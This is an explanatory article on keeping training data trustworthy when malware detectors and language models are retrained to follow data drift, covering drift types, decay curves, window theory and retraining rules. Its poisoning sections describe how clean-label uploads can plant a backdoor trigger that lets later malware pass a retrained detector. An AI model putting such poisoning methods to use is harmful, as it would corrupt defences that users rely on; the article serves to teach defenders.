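# Keeping training data trustworthy when models must be updated often

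## Changing data, retraining and poisoning: the basic terms

A malware detector is software that sorts programs into malicious and harmless. Many detectors learn to do this from examples. Engineers collect a large set of programs, attach a label to each (the right answer, here "malicious" or "harmless"), and fit a model that predicts the label from features of the file, such as the permissions it requests or the system functions it calls. Suppose a security company trains a detector on last year's programs and ships it in January. New programs appear each month, and the detector misclassifies some of them, so the company gathers new samples every month, labels them and trains the detector again. Many of those samples come from public feeds that anyone can contribute to, and some contributors write malware.

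A developer who updates a language model with newly collected web pages is in a similar position, because the model needs the new material but strangers wrote it. The detector is the simpler case because the right answer for each example is one of only two options.

One existing data feed is VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. Any user can upload a file, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*, and more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services inspect the uploads. The companies behind the scanners use the results to improve their own products, and paying customers can obtain the files. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) estimate that a detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs. Harmless software is harder to collect than malware because it includes every custom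 tool and every old version of every popular application.

Malware authors also use VirusTotal to test their files. In *Android Malware Development on Public Malware Scanning Platforms*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues searched 153 million submissions from 102 days beginning in October 2015. They identified 1,623 submitters who appeared to be developing Android malware, changing their files in response to the scan reports. These submitters uploaded 13,855 samples, 64% of which passed every scanner on first submission. They wanted to escape detection, and there is no sign that they meant to corrupt anyone's training data. But a company that took its labels from the first scan would have labelled most of these samples harmless.

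### How the data change

Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Drift is distribution shift that builds up over time. If *x* is a program's features and *y* is its label, a shift can involve P(*x*), how often each combination of features occurs; P(*y*), how common each class is; or P(*y*|*x*), the probability of each label given the features. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) gives a malware example of each.

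A change in inputs (covariate shift) occurs when programs start calling some system functions more often and others less. A new version of Android might add a function that thousands of ordinary apps adopt within months. The detector was trained on few programs like these and may misclassify them, but every label in the company's archive is still correct. Adding examples of the new programs to the archive can fix the problem.

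A change in how common each class is (label shift, or prior probability shift) occurs when, say, malware becomes more prevalent. Old labels survive this as well, and the company may not even need to retrain. If malicious programs look as they did before and there are simply more of them, Bayes' theorem gives the correction, as *Shift Happens* (2021) sets out:

$$P_{new}(y|x) \propto P_{old}(y|x) \cdot \frac{P_{new}(y)}{P_{old}(y)}$$

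Suppose malware made up 10% of programs at training time and makes up 20% now. The odds that a program is malware have risen from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. If the detector gives a program a 50% chance of being malware, multiplying those even odds by 2.25 gives corrected odds of 2.25:1, or a probability of about 69%. This correction requires an estimate of the new prevalence, but no relabeling of files.

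Concept drift is drift in which the right answer for the same input changes. Barbero and colleagues' example is a new malware family that the detector's features cannot distinguish from harmless apps. The old apps are still harmless, but their feature pattern no longer reliably indicates that an app is harmless, so archived examples with that pattern now train the model to misclassify the new family. The reverse can also happen. *CITADEL* (2025), which describes an Android detector, lists harmless software that comes to mimic malicious behaviour among the causes of drift. Old "malicious" labels then mislead the model. Labels can also become wrong when analysts revise their idea of what counts as malware. No formula can correct for these changes, because nobody knows in advance how the relation between features and labels will change. The company needs fresh labels, and it may need to drop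 or correct old ones. If two programs share every feature but differ in label, it also needs better features.

In practice, these kinds of change occur together. Barbero and colleagues warn that working out how much error each one causes can be extremely difficult, and security researchers understandably tend to call all of them "concept drift". But this blurs a distinction that matters to anyone with an archive of labelled data. A change in inputs or class frequencies leaves the old labels correct, if incomplete, whereas concept drift in the strict sense makes some of them wrong, and nothing in the archive shows which.

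Malware is especially prone to these changes because its developers benefit from them. They rewrite it to add functions and evade detectors (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026, *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*). Using two Android datasets, *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) separately estimated shifts in the inputs and in the relation between inputs and labels, and found that both grew over the first year after training.

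### Ways to update a model

An update is any further training on newer data that changes or replaces a deployed model. In the usual routine for detectors, according to *Trident* (2026), experts periodically label a selection of new samples, add them to the training set and retrain. Retraining here could mean either changing the existing model or replacing it.

The company can discard the old model and train a new one from scratch on a training window, meaning a chosen stretch of recent data. Shortening the window drops old data sooner, including examples whose labels are now wrong because of concept drift, but leaves fewer examples to learn from. Data outside the window has no direct influence on the new model.

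Alternatively, the company can fine-tune the model, which means keeping its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and continuing to train them on newer data. This usually takes less computing than retraining from scratch, and it can work better. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) compares retraining from scratch ("cold start") with fine-tuning ("warm start") for neural-network detectors that receive a small number of new labels each month, 50 apps a month in the tuning runs. Fine-tuning gave better results. Old data can also keep influencing a fine-tuned model after the company has deleted the files, which is useful if the data were good. The choice between the two approaches often depends on the type of model. In their monthly updates, Alam and colleagues retrain detectors built from decision trees from scratch and fine-tune their neural networks.

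The last option is to update the model as each program arrives. DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, worked this way, and after its initial training it used its own predictions as labels instead of human ones. Alam and colleagues report that its performance dropped suddenly and severely when later researchers tested it with realistic proportions of malware. Wrong predictions had become training labels, which produced more wrong predictions. Researchers call this self-poisoning, and it requires no attacker. Updating on each file as it arrives also removes a convenient chance to inspect the data before it changes the model, which a company would have if it collected a month of samples before training.

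### Trusted data

Trusted data are examples that someone has checked well enough to rely on for training or testing. Each example needs a known source, a correct label, and some assurance that nobody has altered it since collection. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, recommends tools for tracing sources and detecting alterations. These include a signed log of where each item came from and cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that no longer match if anyone changes the file.

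Data can easily have one of these properties without the others. A matching hash is good evidence that the stored file is the one the company collected in March, but not that the label it was given then was right. Knowing the source doesn't establish that either, because a reputable source can mislabel a program and an anonymous upload can be labeled correctly. The detector's training files often come from anonymous sources and are labeled by a pool of antivirus engines, so most of the training set is not trusted in any strong sense. Severi and colleagues describe companies mixing these outside files with small sets that the companies have vetted themselves. Those sets are small because vetting takes specialists and the number of incoming files is enormous.

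A single check covers only the files inspected, because an uploader who sends honest samples for six months can send poisoned ones in the seventh. Labels that were correct when checked can also become wrong through concept drift. The NSA guidance therefore calls for verification each time new data or user feedback enters the model, and for cleaning the data before every round of training. The company that retrains its detector every month would need twelve inspections a year instead of one.

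### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what the trained model does. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's goal.

In an availability attack, the attacker aims to do general damage. In a 2008 example, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email. A filter trained on it began blocking legitimate messages, which makes a filter useless if it happens often enough. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to cause only one or a few chosen errors, such as letting a particular program pass.

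The remaining aim is a backdoor, planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. Severi and colleagues state the goal formally. Let *F* be the detector that clean data would have produced and *F_b* the poisoned one. The attacker wants *F_b*(*x*) = *F*(*x*) for every ordinary program, and wants *F_b* to classify as harmless any malicious program that carries the trigger. A targeted attack gets one program past the detector, whereas a backdoor works for any malware the attacker later releases with the trigger. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the input at the time of use, but the second step takes almost no extra effort for someone who writes malware.

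General damage is also easier to detect than a backdoor because, as NIST points out, it usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. A backdoor that meets the formal goal does not change those figures.

Attackers also use different methods. The crude one is label flipping, which means supplying false labels. In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct and the attacker crafts the example itself. An attacker targeting the malware detector would take harmless programs, add an inconspicuous combination of feature values, and upload them. The antivirus engines would correctly label them harmless, and the company would download them with that label. At the next retraining, the model would learn to associate the combination with harmlessness, and the attacker could then build it into real malware. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks with false labels, but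 they suit this industry, where outsiders can supply the programs but antivirus engines assign the labels.

That fit determines what researchers usually let the attacker control. Severi and colleagues assume the attacker can submit files but cannot set their labels, which come from other companies' engines, or touch the training process, which security companies run themselves. (This leaves aside whether someone could influence the engines' verdicts indirectly.) Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary more. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data and the model's design and settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most query the finished model. Severi and colleagues begin with a nearly unrestricted attacker, then take away part of the data, access to the model, knowledge of its architecture, and finally the freedom to make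 changes that would stop the program from running. Success rates for the nearly unrestricted attacker describe a worst case and are not forecasts.

Poisoning and natural drift can look alike, which is a problem for anyone who retrains to keep up with drift. The NSA guidance suggests as a rule of thumb that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This rule is weak for malware because unpoisoned data can change abruptly too: Barbero and colleagues observe that malware authors switch behaviour suddenly when defences improve. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor also has every reason to avoid abrupt changes.

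NIST describes a poisoning attack outside malware detection that exploits retraining done to keep up with drift. Some industrial plants use learned detectors to spot attacks on their control systems. A plant's normal signals drift over the years, so operators often retrain the detector on recent readings. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while operators collect those readings can teach the detector to accept such signals, so the real attack later goes unnoticed.

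### An early statement of the problem

The worry that retraining exposes a system to attack is about as old as the study of poisoning. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Barreno and colleagues published *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* the same year. In *Curie*, Laishram and Phoha (2016) credited Barreno and colleagues with the point and wrote, "Retraining the system opens up an attack surface". Their example was a login system that recognises people by traits such as the way they walk. Because these traits change, the system stores recent data in a buffer and retrains after a fixed interval, or when performance falls below a threshold. An adversary who partly controls the environment that the data come from can slip crafted examples into the buffer.

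Laishram and Phoha used 2,500 images of handwritten zeros and ones, and assumed an attacker who knew everything about the classifier and could attach false labels. Adding 125 poisoned points, 5% of the data, cut accuracy from 99.2% to 85.1%. Their filter, Curie, sits between the buffer and the training step. It groups examples by their features, adds the label as a heavily weighted extra coordinate, and discards points that then lie far from the rest of their group. With the filter, accuracy was 99.0%. They did not build the full retraining loop, so these figures cover one poisoned training set and don't show how an attack would develop over successive updates.

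The filter also depends on the attacker mislabelling examples. A clean-label example has the same label as its neighbours, so such a filter has much less to detect. Concept drift can lead the filter to remove correctly labelled data. If a new malware family resembles ordinary apps, its first correctly labelled samples would sit among harmless programs with the label "malicious". Curie removes samples whose labels disagree with their neighbours', so it would discard the data the company was retraining to learn from.

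## How fast training data go out of date, and how much must be replaced

A company that retrains its malware detector every month assumes that its training data stay useful for about a month. It can test this assumption on files it already has by training a detector on programs from one year, say 2014, and then scoring it, without retraining, on the programs from each month from January 2015 onward. A plot of the monthly scores over time is called a decay curve, and it estimates how the detector would have performed if the company had shipped it and never updated it.

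### Testing in time order

For years, malware researchers mostly used k-fold cross-validation instead. They shuffled programs of all dates together, split them into parts (usually ten), trained on all but one part, tested on the one left out, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this method overstates a detector's performance, by running two published detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. DREBIN is a linear classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests. MaMaDroid uses a large set of decision trees to classify apps by which functions call which.

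Pendlebury and colleagues scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags). Accuracy would be a poor guide because a detector that never flags anything is right for about 90% of these apps. Under cross-validation, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

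The gap arises because malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split puts a few members of almost every family into the training set, so the detector only has to recognise relatives of programs in that set. In real use, whole families appear that nobody had labelled when the company trained the detector. With a random split, the detector trains on examples from these later families, so the test results don't show the decay.

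A classifier can also score well by telling new apps from old ones if the harmless apps in its data come from a later period than the malicious ones. For instance, it may pick up on system functions that did not exist when the malware was written. Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for fair tests. Every training program must be older than every test program. Within each test period, the harmless and malicious programs must come from the same dates. The share of malware in the test must also match the share in the wild. MaMaDroid's original paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99, but on data that were 86% malware. With so few harmless apps to flag by mistake, precision rises even if the detector is no better.

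To compare whole curves, they average the monthly scores. If *f*(*k*) is the score in month *k* and there are *N* months, the "area under time" is

$$AUT(f,N) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(k+1)+f(k)}{2}$$

A detector that scored perfectly every month would average 1. Over 24 months, DREBIN averaged 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32, and a neural network using DREBIN's features 0.64. These averages hide a change over time: DREBIN beat the neural network for the first few months and did worse than it later. The early months matter most to a company that retrains often, so it might reasonably choose DREBIN despite the lower average.

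A decay curve is reliable only if its labels are, and labels take time to settle. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their data in December 2016 partly because earlier work had found that antivirus verdicts become stable after about a year. They also left out the roughly 13% of apps that only one to three antivirus engines had flagged. A curve with reliable labels is therefore about a year behind and omits the apps that are hardest to label.

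Drift may be unusually strong on Android. In a longer paper also called *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the Android data to 259,230 apps over five years and added case studies of Windows programs and PDF files, where they found drift less pronounced. Newer Android data also show a large decline. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of model on apps from 2013 and tested them on apps from as late as 2025. When the models used features read from an app's files without running the app, their F1 scores were about 90% on apps from 2014, about 40% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and between 28% and 36% on apps from 2018 to 2025. Most of the loss came in the first three or four years. Scores also varied a lot from year to year, and some models that combined several kinds of features did better on the later period than on 2016 and 2017, so a detector's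 age alone is only a rough guide to how much its performance has declined.

Kamol and colleagues also compared each year's feature values with those of 2013, separately for malware and harmless apps, and found that the harmless apps had changed more. They attributed this to changes in Android's system functions, software frameworks and development habits. A company that refreshed only its malware collection would miss much of the drift.

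### Why a monitor without labels can miss drift

Detecting staleness without labelling anything would take much less work. Many monitoring tools are meant to do this by comparing the features of incoming programs with those of the training set and raising an alarm when the two differ. Some also track the model's outputs, such as its confidence.

All of these quantities depend only on the inputs, since a fixed model's confidence is a function of the input. In the notation of the previous section, they can respond to a change in P(*x*) but not to a change in P(*y*|*x*). Suppose 1% of apps show a certain combination of features, and in spring all of them are harmless. By autumn the combination still appears in 1% of apps, but half of those are malware. The monitor's reading is unchanged, but the detector, which learned to classify apps with this combination as harmless, now misses all of the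 malicious ones.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) demonstrated this on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. Solozobov introduced artificial changes into the data and tracked four label-free measures: the distribution of the model's scores, the distribution of the features, and two measures of the model's confidence. Changes to the features moved the measures. When he changed only the relation between features and outcomes, none of the four measures changed at all in any time window. This result was certain in advance, because none of the measures uses the outcomes. It confirms the blind spot but doesn't measure how often real drift changes only that relation.

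*Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that such monitors rely on the assumption that the inputs and the right answers usually change together. For malware that often holds, since a new family tends to bring new code. But malware authors want their programs to look like harmless ones, and the better they succeed, the less the inputs change.

Input monitors also raise alarms about harmless changes. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) notes that each false alarm wastes labelling effort, because someone has to check whether the change matters. With enough data, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every statistical test for a change in the data was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

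So the company needs many fresh labels just to find out whether its detector is stale. Suppose it labels 400 programs chosen at random from last month, 40 of them are malicious, and the detector caught 32 of the 40. The estimated detection rate is 80%, give or take about 12 percentage points, so a real fall from 80% to 70% could easily go unnoticed. Cutting the margin of error to about 4 points would take about 4,000 labels.

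In other fields, the labels may not exist yet. According to Solozobov, a bank waits 30 to 180 days to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, and 12 to 36 months to learn the outcome of a consumer loan.

### Decay in web text

Language models avoid part of this problem because they learn to predict the next token (a word or word fragment), and the text itself contains the right answer. A developer can therefore measure a model's loss, or how badly it predicts the text, on each new month of web pages without paying anyone to label them.

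But raw loss is hard to interpret, because some years' text is easier to predict than others'. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes a similar problem with benchmark scores. When asked about news articles from 2007 to 2020, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna models did better on the later articles. On a test of matching citations to scientific papers, they did worse on the later papers, and neither trend alone shows how stale a model is.

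To separate the two effects, they compared each model with one trained on text from the same year as the test. Let *L*(*s*,*t*) be the loss on text from year *t* of a model trained on text from year *s*. Then the excess loss is

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

The second term is the loss of a model that is up to date for year *t*, so the difficulty of that year's text largely cancels out. The same correction would help with malware detectors, which may do badly in a given month because they are old or because that month's malware is hard to recognise. Comparison with a second detector trained on recent programs would help to tell these apart.

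Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model on each year of data in three large corpora, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, which together cover 2013 to 2025. All three consist of filtered pages from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large part of the web and publishes the copies. Each model had 411 million parameters and trained on about 8.2 billion tokens, which is small by current standards. In all three corpora, excess loss was lowest when the training and test years were close together and rose smoothly as the gap between them grew.

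Models also did worse when they were trained on an earlier year and tested on a later one than when the years were reversed. A likely reason is that later pages still discuss older events and products, whereas no page from 2014 can mention something that first appeared in 2020. The malware detectors had shown the same asymmetry. When Pendlebury and colleagues tested DREBIN on apps older than its training data, its F1 was 0.76, compared with 0.58 on newer apps. A deployed model always runs on data newer than its training data, so a test that mixes both directions will underestimate the decay.

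Documents became longer and easier to compress, and the mix of topics and parts of speech moved steadily away from the 2013 mix. To measure change in meaning, Thomas and colleagues converted documents into embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings near each other) and tracked the average position for each year. Over the years covered, the average within a single corpus moved about as far as the 2013 distance between two different corpora, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC.

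Some of this change came from how the pages were collected. The sharpest shift in topics came in 2017, when Common Crawl began to include pages within two links of the million most popular sites. The number of distinct websites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two corpora. A developer who saw only the data might mistake this change in method for a sudden change in the web. AI-written text also contributed. An automated detector's estimate of its share was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose sharply. The other trends began years earlier, so AI-written text can't be the main cause of the long-term shift.

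### How much old data to keep

Old data can be less useful than new data, and can also pull a model towards answers that are no longer right, so keeping everything can make the model less accurate. A dataset of news headlines shows both effects. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, used 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017, about 2,703 a month, each filed under one of 41 categories. The task is to predict the category from the headline. They built the benchmark to test a defence against poisoning, but first they measured how accuracy without an attack depends on the length of the training window.

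To simulate monthly updates, they took each of the last 35 months, trained a classifier on the *n* months before it, and tested the classifier on that month. The classifier was a linear layer on top of RoBERTa, an existing language model that turned each headline into 768 numbers and did not change during training. The test covered 91,329 headlines in all.

| Training window | All categories | World News | Politics | Travel | College |
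|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 54.09% | 59.00% | 62.13% | 52.30% | 42.30% |
| 3 months | 53.77% | 46.59% | 57.52% | 56.65% | 49.30% |
| 6 months | 53.47% | 36.79% | 55.36% | 59.46% | 51.68% |
| 9 months | 53.43% | 31.39% | 54.31% | 61.63% | 54.20% |
| 12 months | 53.15% | 25.56% | 53.96% | 62.26% | 57.28% |

Training on twelve months of headlines instead of one lowered average accuracy by about a percentage point, but the effect varied widely by category. As the training window grew, accuracy fell by more than half on World News but rose by ten points on Travel and fifteen on College.

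Wang and Feizi attribute the losses to drift and the gains to having more examples. That fits the pattern, although the table doesn't show what kind of drift occurred. Most categories were used in only some of the months. If World News was rare or missing in the older months, the longer window would train the classifier to treat that category as unlikely. If editors used to file such stories under another heading, the old labels would be wrong by today's standard, which is concept drift in the strict sense. Either way, a single window length for all 41 categories was a poor compromise, and the company with a malware detector should expect the same for its malware families.

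A longer window changes both the number of examples and their age. Thomas and colleagues separated the effects of the two in an experiment on identifying the type of programming flaw behind a software vulnerability from its description. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, on a fixed number of expert-labelled examples, drawn either from all earlier years or from the latest year only. The recent examples gave higher average accuracy the following year for every year and label budget they tried, by 2.63 percentage points overall. The gain is modest but requires no extra labelling.

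### The best window and the error floor

*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) sets out a mathematical theory of this trade-off, including a rule for how the best window depends on the speed of drift. The theory assumes that labelled examples arrive one at a time, each drawn independently of the others. The distribution they come from may drift, but the probability of any event changes by at most Δ between one example and the next. If Δ is 0.00001, then over 1,000 examples no event can become more or less likely by more than one percentage point.

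The company trains on the latest *r* examples and wants to do well on the programs arriving now. Two errors stand in its way. The statistical error comes from having only a limited sample. It is about √(ν/*r*), where ν measures how flexible the family of models is. (Formally ν is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that models in the family can sort into two classes in every possible way. A linear classifier with *d* features has a VC dimension of *d* + 1.) The drift error comes from using examples that are out of date. The oldest example in the window comes from a distribution at most about *r*Δ away from the present one, so the drift error is at most *r*Δ. Leaving out constant factors, the total is

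$$\text{error} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\nu}{r}} + r\Delta$$

More examples shrink the first term and enlarge the second. To find the best *r*, set the derivative to zero:

$$-\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\nu}\,r^{-3/2} + \Delta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r = \left(\frac{\nu}{4\Delta^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

Putting this value back into the bound gives

$$\text{error} \lesssim 1.89\,(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}$$

With ν = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the best window is 2,924 examples. The table compares it with some other choices.

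| Examples in window | Statistical error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.141 | 0.005 | 0.146 |
| 2,924 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 50,000 | 0.014 | 0.500 | 0.514 |

The total of 0.088 is the most that any model's error rate on the training window can differ from its error rate on current programs, for every model in the family. Training picks the model with the lowest error rate on the window, so on current programs that model's error rate can exceed that of the best model in the family by at most twice the total, or 0.176.

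If drift becomes eight times faster, the best window shrinks by three quarters, to 731 examples, and the bound doubles to 0.175. The company must discard examples sooner, which leaves too few to learn as accurately as before. Its archive may hold millions of older programs, but adding them would raise the bound.

Without drift, the error is about √(ν/*r*) and goes to zero as examples accumulate. The main difference with steady drift is that the error has a floor that no choice of window gets below. This floor applies to other methods too. Mazzetto and Upfal credit the (νΔ)^(1/3) rate for binary classifiers to a 1998 paper by Long, and note that it is tight. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) explains what tightness means for the related problem of estimating how often each of *k* outcomes occurs. For any algorithm, some sequence of distributions,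 drifting no faster than allowed, makes the expected error at least of that order.

The same cube root appears in other problems. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) covers models that output a range of plausible answers, for which the best window and the error scale with Δ in the same way. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) covers linear classifiers trained on data with some wrong labels, where the error also has a term that grows as Δ^(1/3).

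The absolute numbers are much less reliable than the scaling. The value ν = 10 describes a very simple model. Kamol and colleagues used 2,390 features from each app's files, so a linear classifier on those features has a ν of 2,391. With Δ still at 0.00001, the bound would be 0.54, which is nearly useless as a guarantee about an error rate. Real classifiers usually do far better than such bounds suggest. The formula is more useful for reasoning about what happens when drift speeds up or labels become scarcer.

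### Labels per day

The formula measures drift per example, but most drift follows the calendar. Malware authors release new versions and Google updates Android whether or not the company is labelling anything. If the distribution moves by *D* per day and the company labels *m* examples per day, spread evenly, then the drift between one labelled example and the next is

$$\Delta = \frac{D}{m}$$

and the error floor becomes

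$$\text{error} \lesssim 1.89\left(\frac{\nu D}{m}\right)^{1/3}$$

Labelling faster reduces the drift between consecutive examples, so the company can include more of them in a window before the oldest go out of date. But the error is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of labels per day, so halving it requires eight times as many labels every day.

If *D* is 0.001 per day and the company labels 100 programs a day, Δ is 0.00001, as above. The best window is then 2,924 examples, which covers about 29 days, and the bound is 0.088. At 800 labels a day, the best window is 11,696 examples, which covers about 15 days, and the bound is 0.044. The company then labels 292,000 programs a year instead of 36,500. It has to do the same the next year, because the error rises to its old level if the company returns to 100 labels a day.

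When a task does not drift, about 1,300 labeled examples give an error bound of 0.088, and about 5,200 give 0.044. Halving the bound takes four times the data, but the company pays for those labels only once.

The same formula implies that if drift doubles in speed, the company must label twice as many programs a day to keep the bound the same. A model family with twice the ν also needs twice as many labels, so a more flexible detector requires more labeling each day under drift. Whether the extra labeling is worthwhile depends on how much better the more flexible detector could perform at its best, which this bound does not include.

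Kamol and colleagues tested the method from *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, which selects programs to label each month and retrains on them. With 400 new labels a month and features from the apps' files, F1 was about 96% on apps from 2014, 87% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 71% on apps from 2018 to 2025. Models without updates had scored about 40% on the 2016–2017 apps and 28–36% on the 2018–2025 apps. The labels made a very large difference, but 400 a month did not keep performance steady. Drift may have sped up, or examples from earlier years may have stayed in the training set too long. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It is also not a direct test of the formula, which assumes evenly spaced random examples and measures a different kind of error.

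### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

The company can't use the formula directly because it doesn't know Δ. Estimating Δ is hard because, in the theory's setting, each distribution produces only one example before the next one replaces it. Mazzetto and Upfal found a way to choose a window without estimating Δ.

Their algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest example and keeps doubling it. At each step, it compares the latest *r* examples with the latest 2*r*. It computes the error rate of every model in the family on both windows and takes the largest difference between the two rates for any one model. If chance could explain that difference, the algorithm accepts the longer window and doubles again. Otherwise, the older half must come from a noticeably different distribution, so the algorithm stops and returns *r*.

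In symbols, the algorithm doubles the window as long as

$$\max_{f}\left|\hat{P}_r(f) - \hat{P}_{2r}(f)\right| \le 4S(r)$$

where the hatted terms are model *f*'s error rates on the two windows and *S*(*r*) is an allowance for random variation that shrinks roughly as 1/√*r*. The reasoning is that doubling the window always reduces the statistical error by a known amount. If the two windows give nearly the same results, the added drift error can't be large enough to outweigh that gain. If they differ clearly, some distribution within the longer window is far from the current one, and no longer window can do much better.

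With high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best window's error, apart from a tiny extra term. When there is no drift, the algorithm keeps doubling the window until it runs out of data. It also copes with sudden changes. If malware authors switched tactics 3,000 examples ago, the algorithm may detect the change by comparing the latest 2,048 examples with the latest 4,096, and the company would then train on the 2,048.

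The algorithm is hard to use in practice, partly because its constant factor is large. One quantity in the proof multiplies the statistical error by 21. Comparing the two windows also means searching over every model in the family, which can be very slow for complicated models. Mazzetto's later paper deals with another weakness, which arises in estimating how often each outcome occurs. The earlier algorithm needs a fixed list of possible outcomes for this problem, but the newer one lets outcomes appear and disappear, which suits a company tracking malware families because new ones keep arriving.

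A more serious problem for malware is that the algorithm assumes examples are independent and honestly submitted. Huang and colleagues found 1,623 apparent malware developers on VirusTotal, who uploaded more than eight files each on average. Many of these files were presumably variants of the same program. A thousand variants hold much less information than a thousand unrelated files, so the algorithm would allow too little for chance and could mistake a burst of near-copies for drift.

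The guarantee doesn't cover someone who uploads files to influence the result. An attacker who uploaded many unusual files at once could make the recent data look different from the older data, and the algorithm would discard the older data. The company would then train on a short window in which the attacker's files made up a larger share.

A simpler alternative is to try several windows and keep the one that does best on the most recent labelled data. Thomas and colleagues did this for language models, comparing models trained on all the FineWeb-Edu text up to a given year with models trained on only the last five years of it. Choosing between the two by the latest year's results gave the better model for the following year in 97% of cases. Choosing by results from five years earlier, on FineWeb-Edu itself, was correct only 51% of the time, which is about chance. The choice of window goes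 out of date too, so the company has to keep checking it with fresh data.

### When old labels keep their value

The error floor describes the worst case, in which the distribution keeps moving at its maximum rate in the direction that most increases the model's error. Actual drift can do less harm, since it may slow down, reverse, or affect parts of the data that make little difference to the classifier's decisions. The formula also leaves out the cost of retraining and assumes the model is updated with every new example.

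Its most important simplification is that Δ measures changes in inputs and labels together. When only the inputs shift, as in the earlier example of a new Android function, Δ can be large even though the old labels all still hold, and a sufficiently flexible detector can keep learning from them. Once the company has labelled enough of the new kinds of app, it can stop labelling for that shift, much as it could for a task without drift.

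This works less well with a simple model. A linear classifier often can't fit every region of the data, so its best fit is a compromise that favours the most common programs. If different programs become common, the best compromise changes, but a large archive of correctly labelled old programs can keep the model close to the old compromise. Giving older examples less weight, or weighting them to match the current mix of programs, reduces the problem without discarding them.

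The need for eight times as many labels every day therefore applies most fully to concept drift. Most real datasets probably fall between concept drift and pure input shift, and the balance varies by subject. In Thomas and colleagues' comparison, models trained on only the last five years of data usually predicted the next year's web pages and medical abstracts better than models trained on everything. On scientific papers from arXiv, dropping older text brought no clear benefit. Thomas and colleagues recommend sampling text less often as it ages rather than discarding it.

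## When to retrain, and what can be done instead

The theory of training windows leaves out the work and risk involved in an update. To release a new detector, the company has to collect and clean data, train the model, test it and send it to customers, and a mistake at any of these steps can leave customers worse off. Since this is true of every update, the company needs a rule for deciding when one is worthwhile.

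### Calendars, drift detectors and costs

Three rules for deciding when to retrain are common. The first is to retrain at fixed intervals, whether or not the data have changed. The second is to retrain when a drift detector, which runs a statistical test, signals a change. ADWIN, a widely used detector from 2007, keeps a window of recent measurements, often the model's errors on labelled examples, and raises an alarm when the older and newer parts of the window differ by more than chance would explain. The third is to retrain only when the errors the company expects to prevent would cost more than the retraining.

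Retraining on a fixed schedule is crude but can work well. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared a fixed schedule with the drift detector ADWIN and with a simpler trigger that retrains when the recent error rate passes a threshold. The tests used one synthetic data stream and two real ones, network traffic and consumer loans. Each rule could retrain 5, 10 or 20 times per stream, and the old model stayed in use until the new one was ready. After sudden or gradual drift, the fixed schedule beat both alternatives, by 8.6 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on the synthetic data and by up to 27 points on the network traffic. The alternatives did better only when the data switched back and forth between two states.

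The threshold trigger used most of its retrainings on random fluctuations before the drift began, while ADWIN missed gradual drift and often left retrainings unused. The test probably favored the calendar schedule, because the drift began halfway through each stream, when that schedule still had about half its retrainings left.

Delays can also make retraining less frequent. In Dasari's simulations, no retraining could start while another was in progress, so a delay longer than the scheduled interval halved the number of retrainings. A company that spends five weeks checking each update would have the same problem with a monthly schedule, unless it worked on two updates at once.

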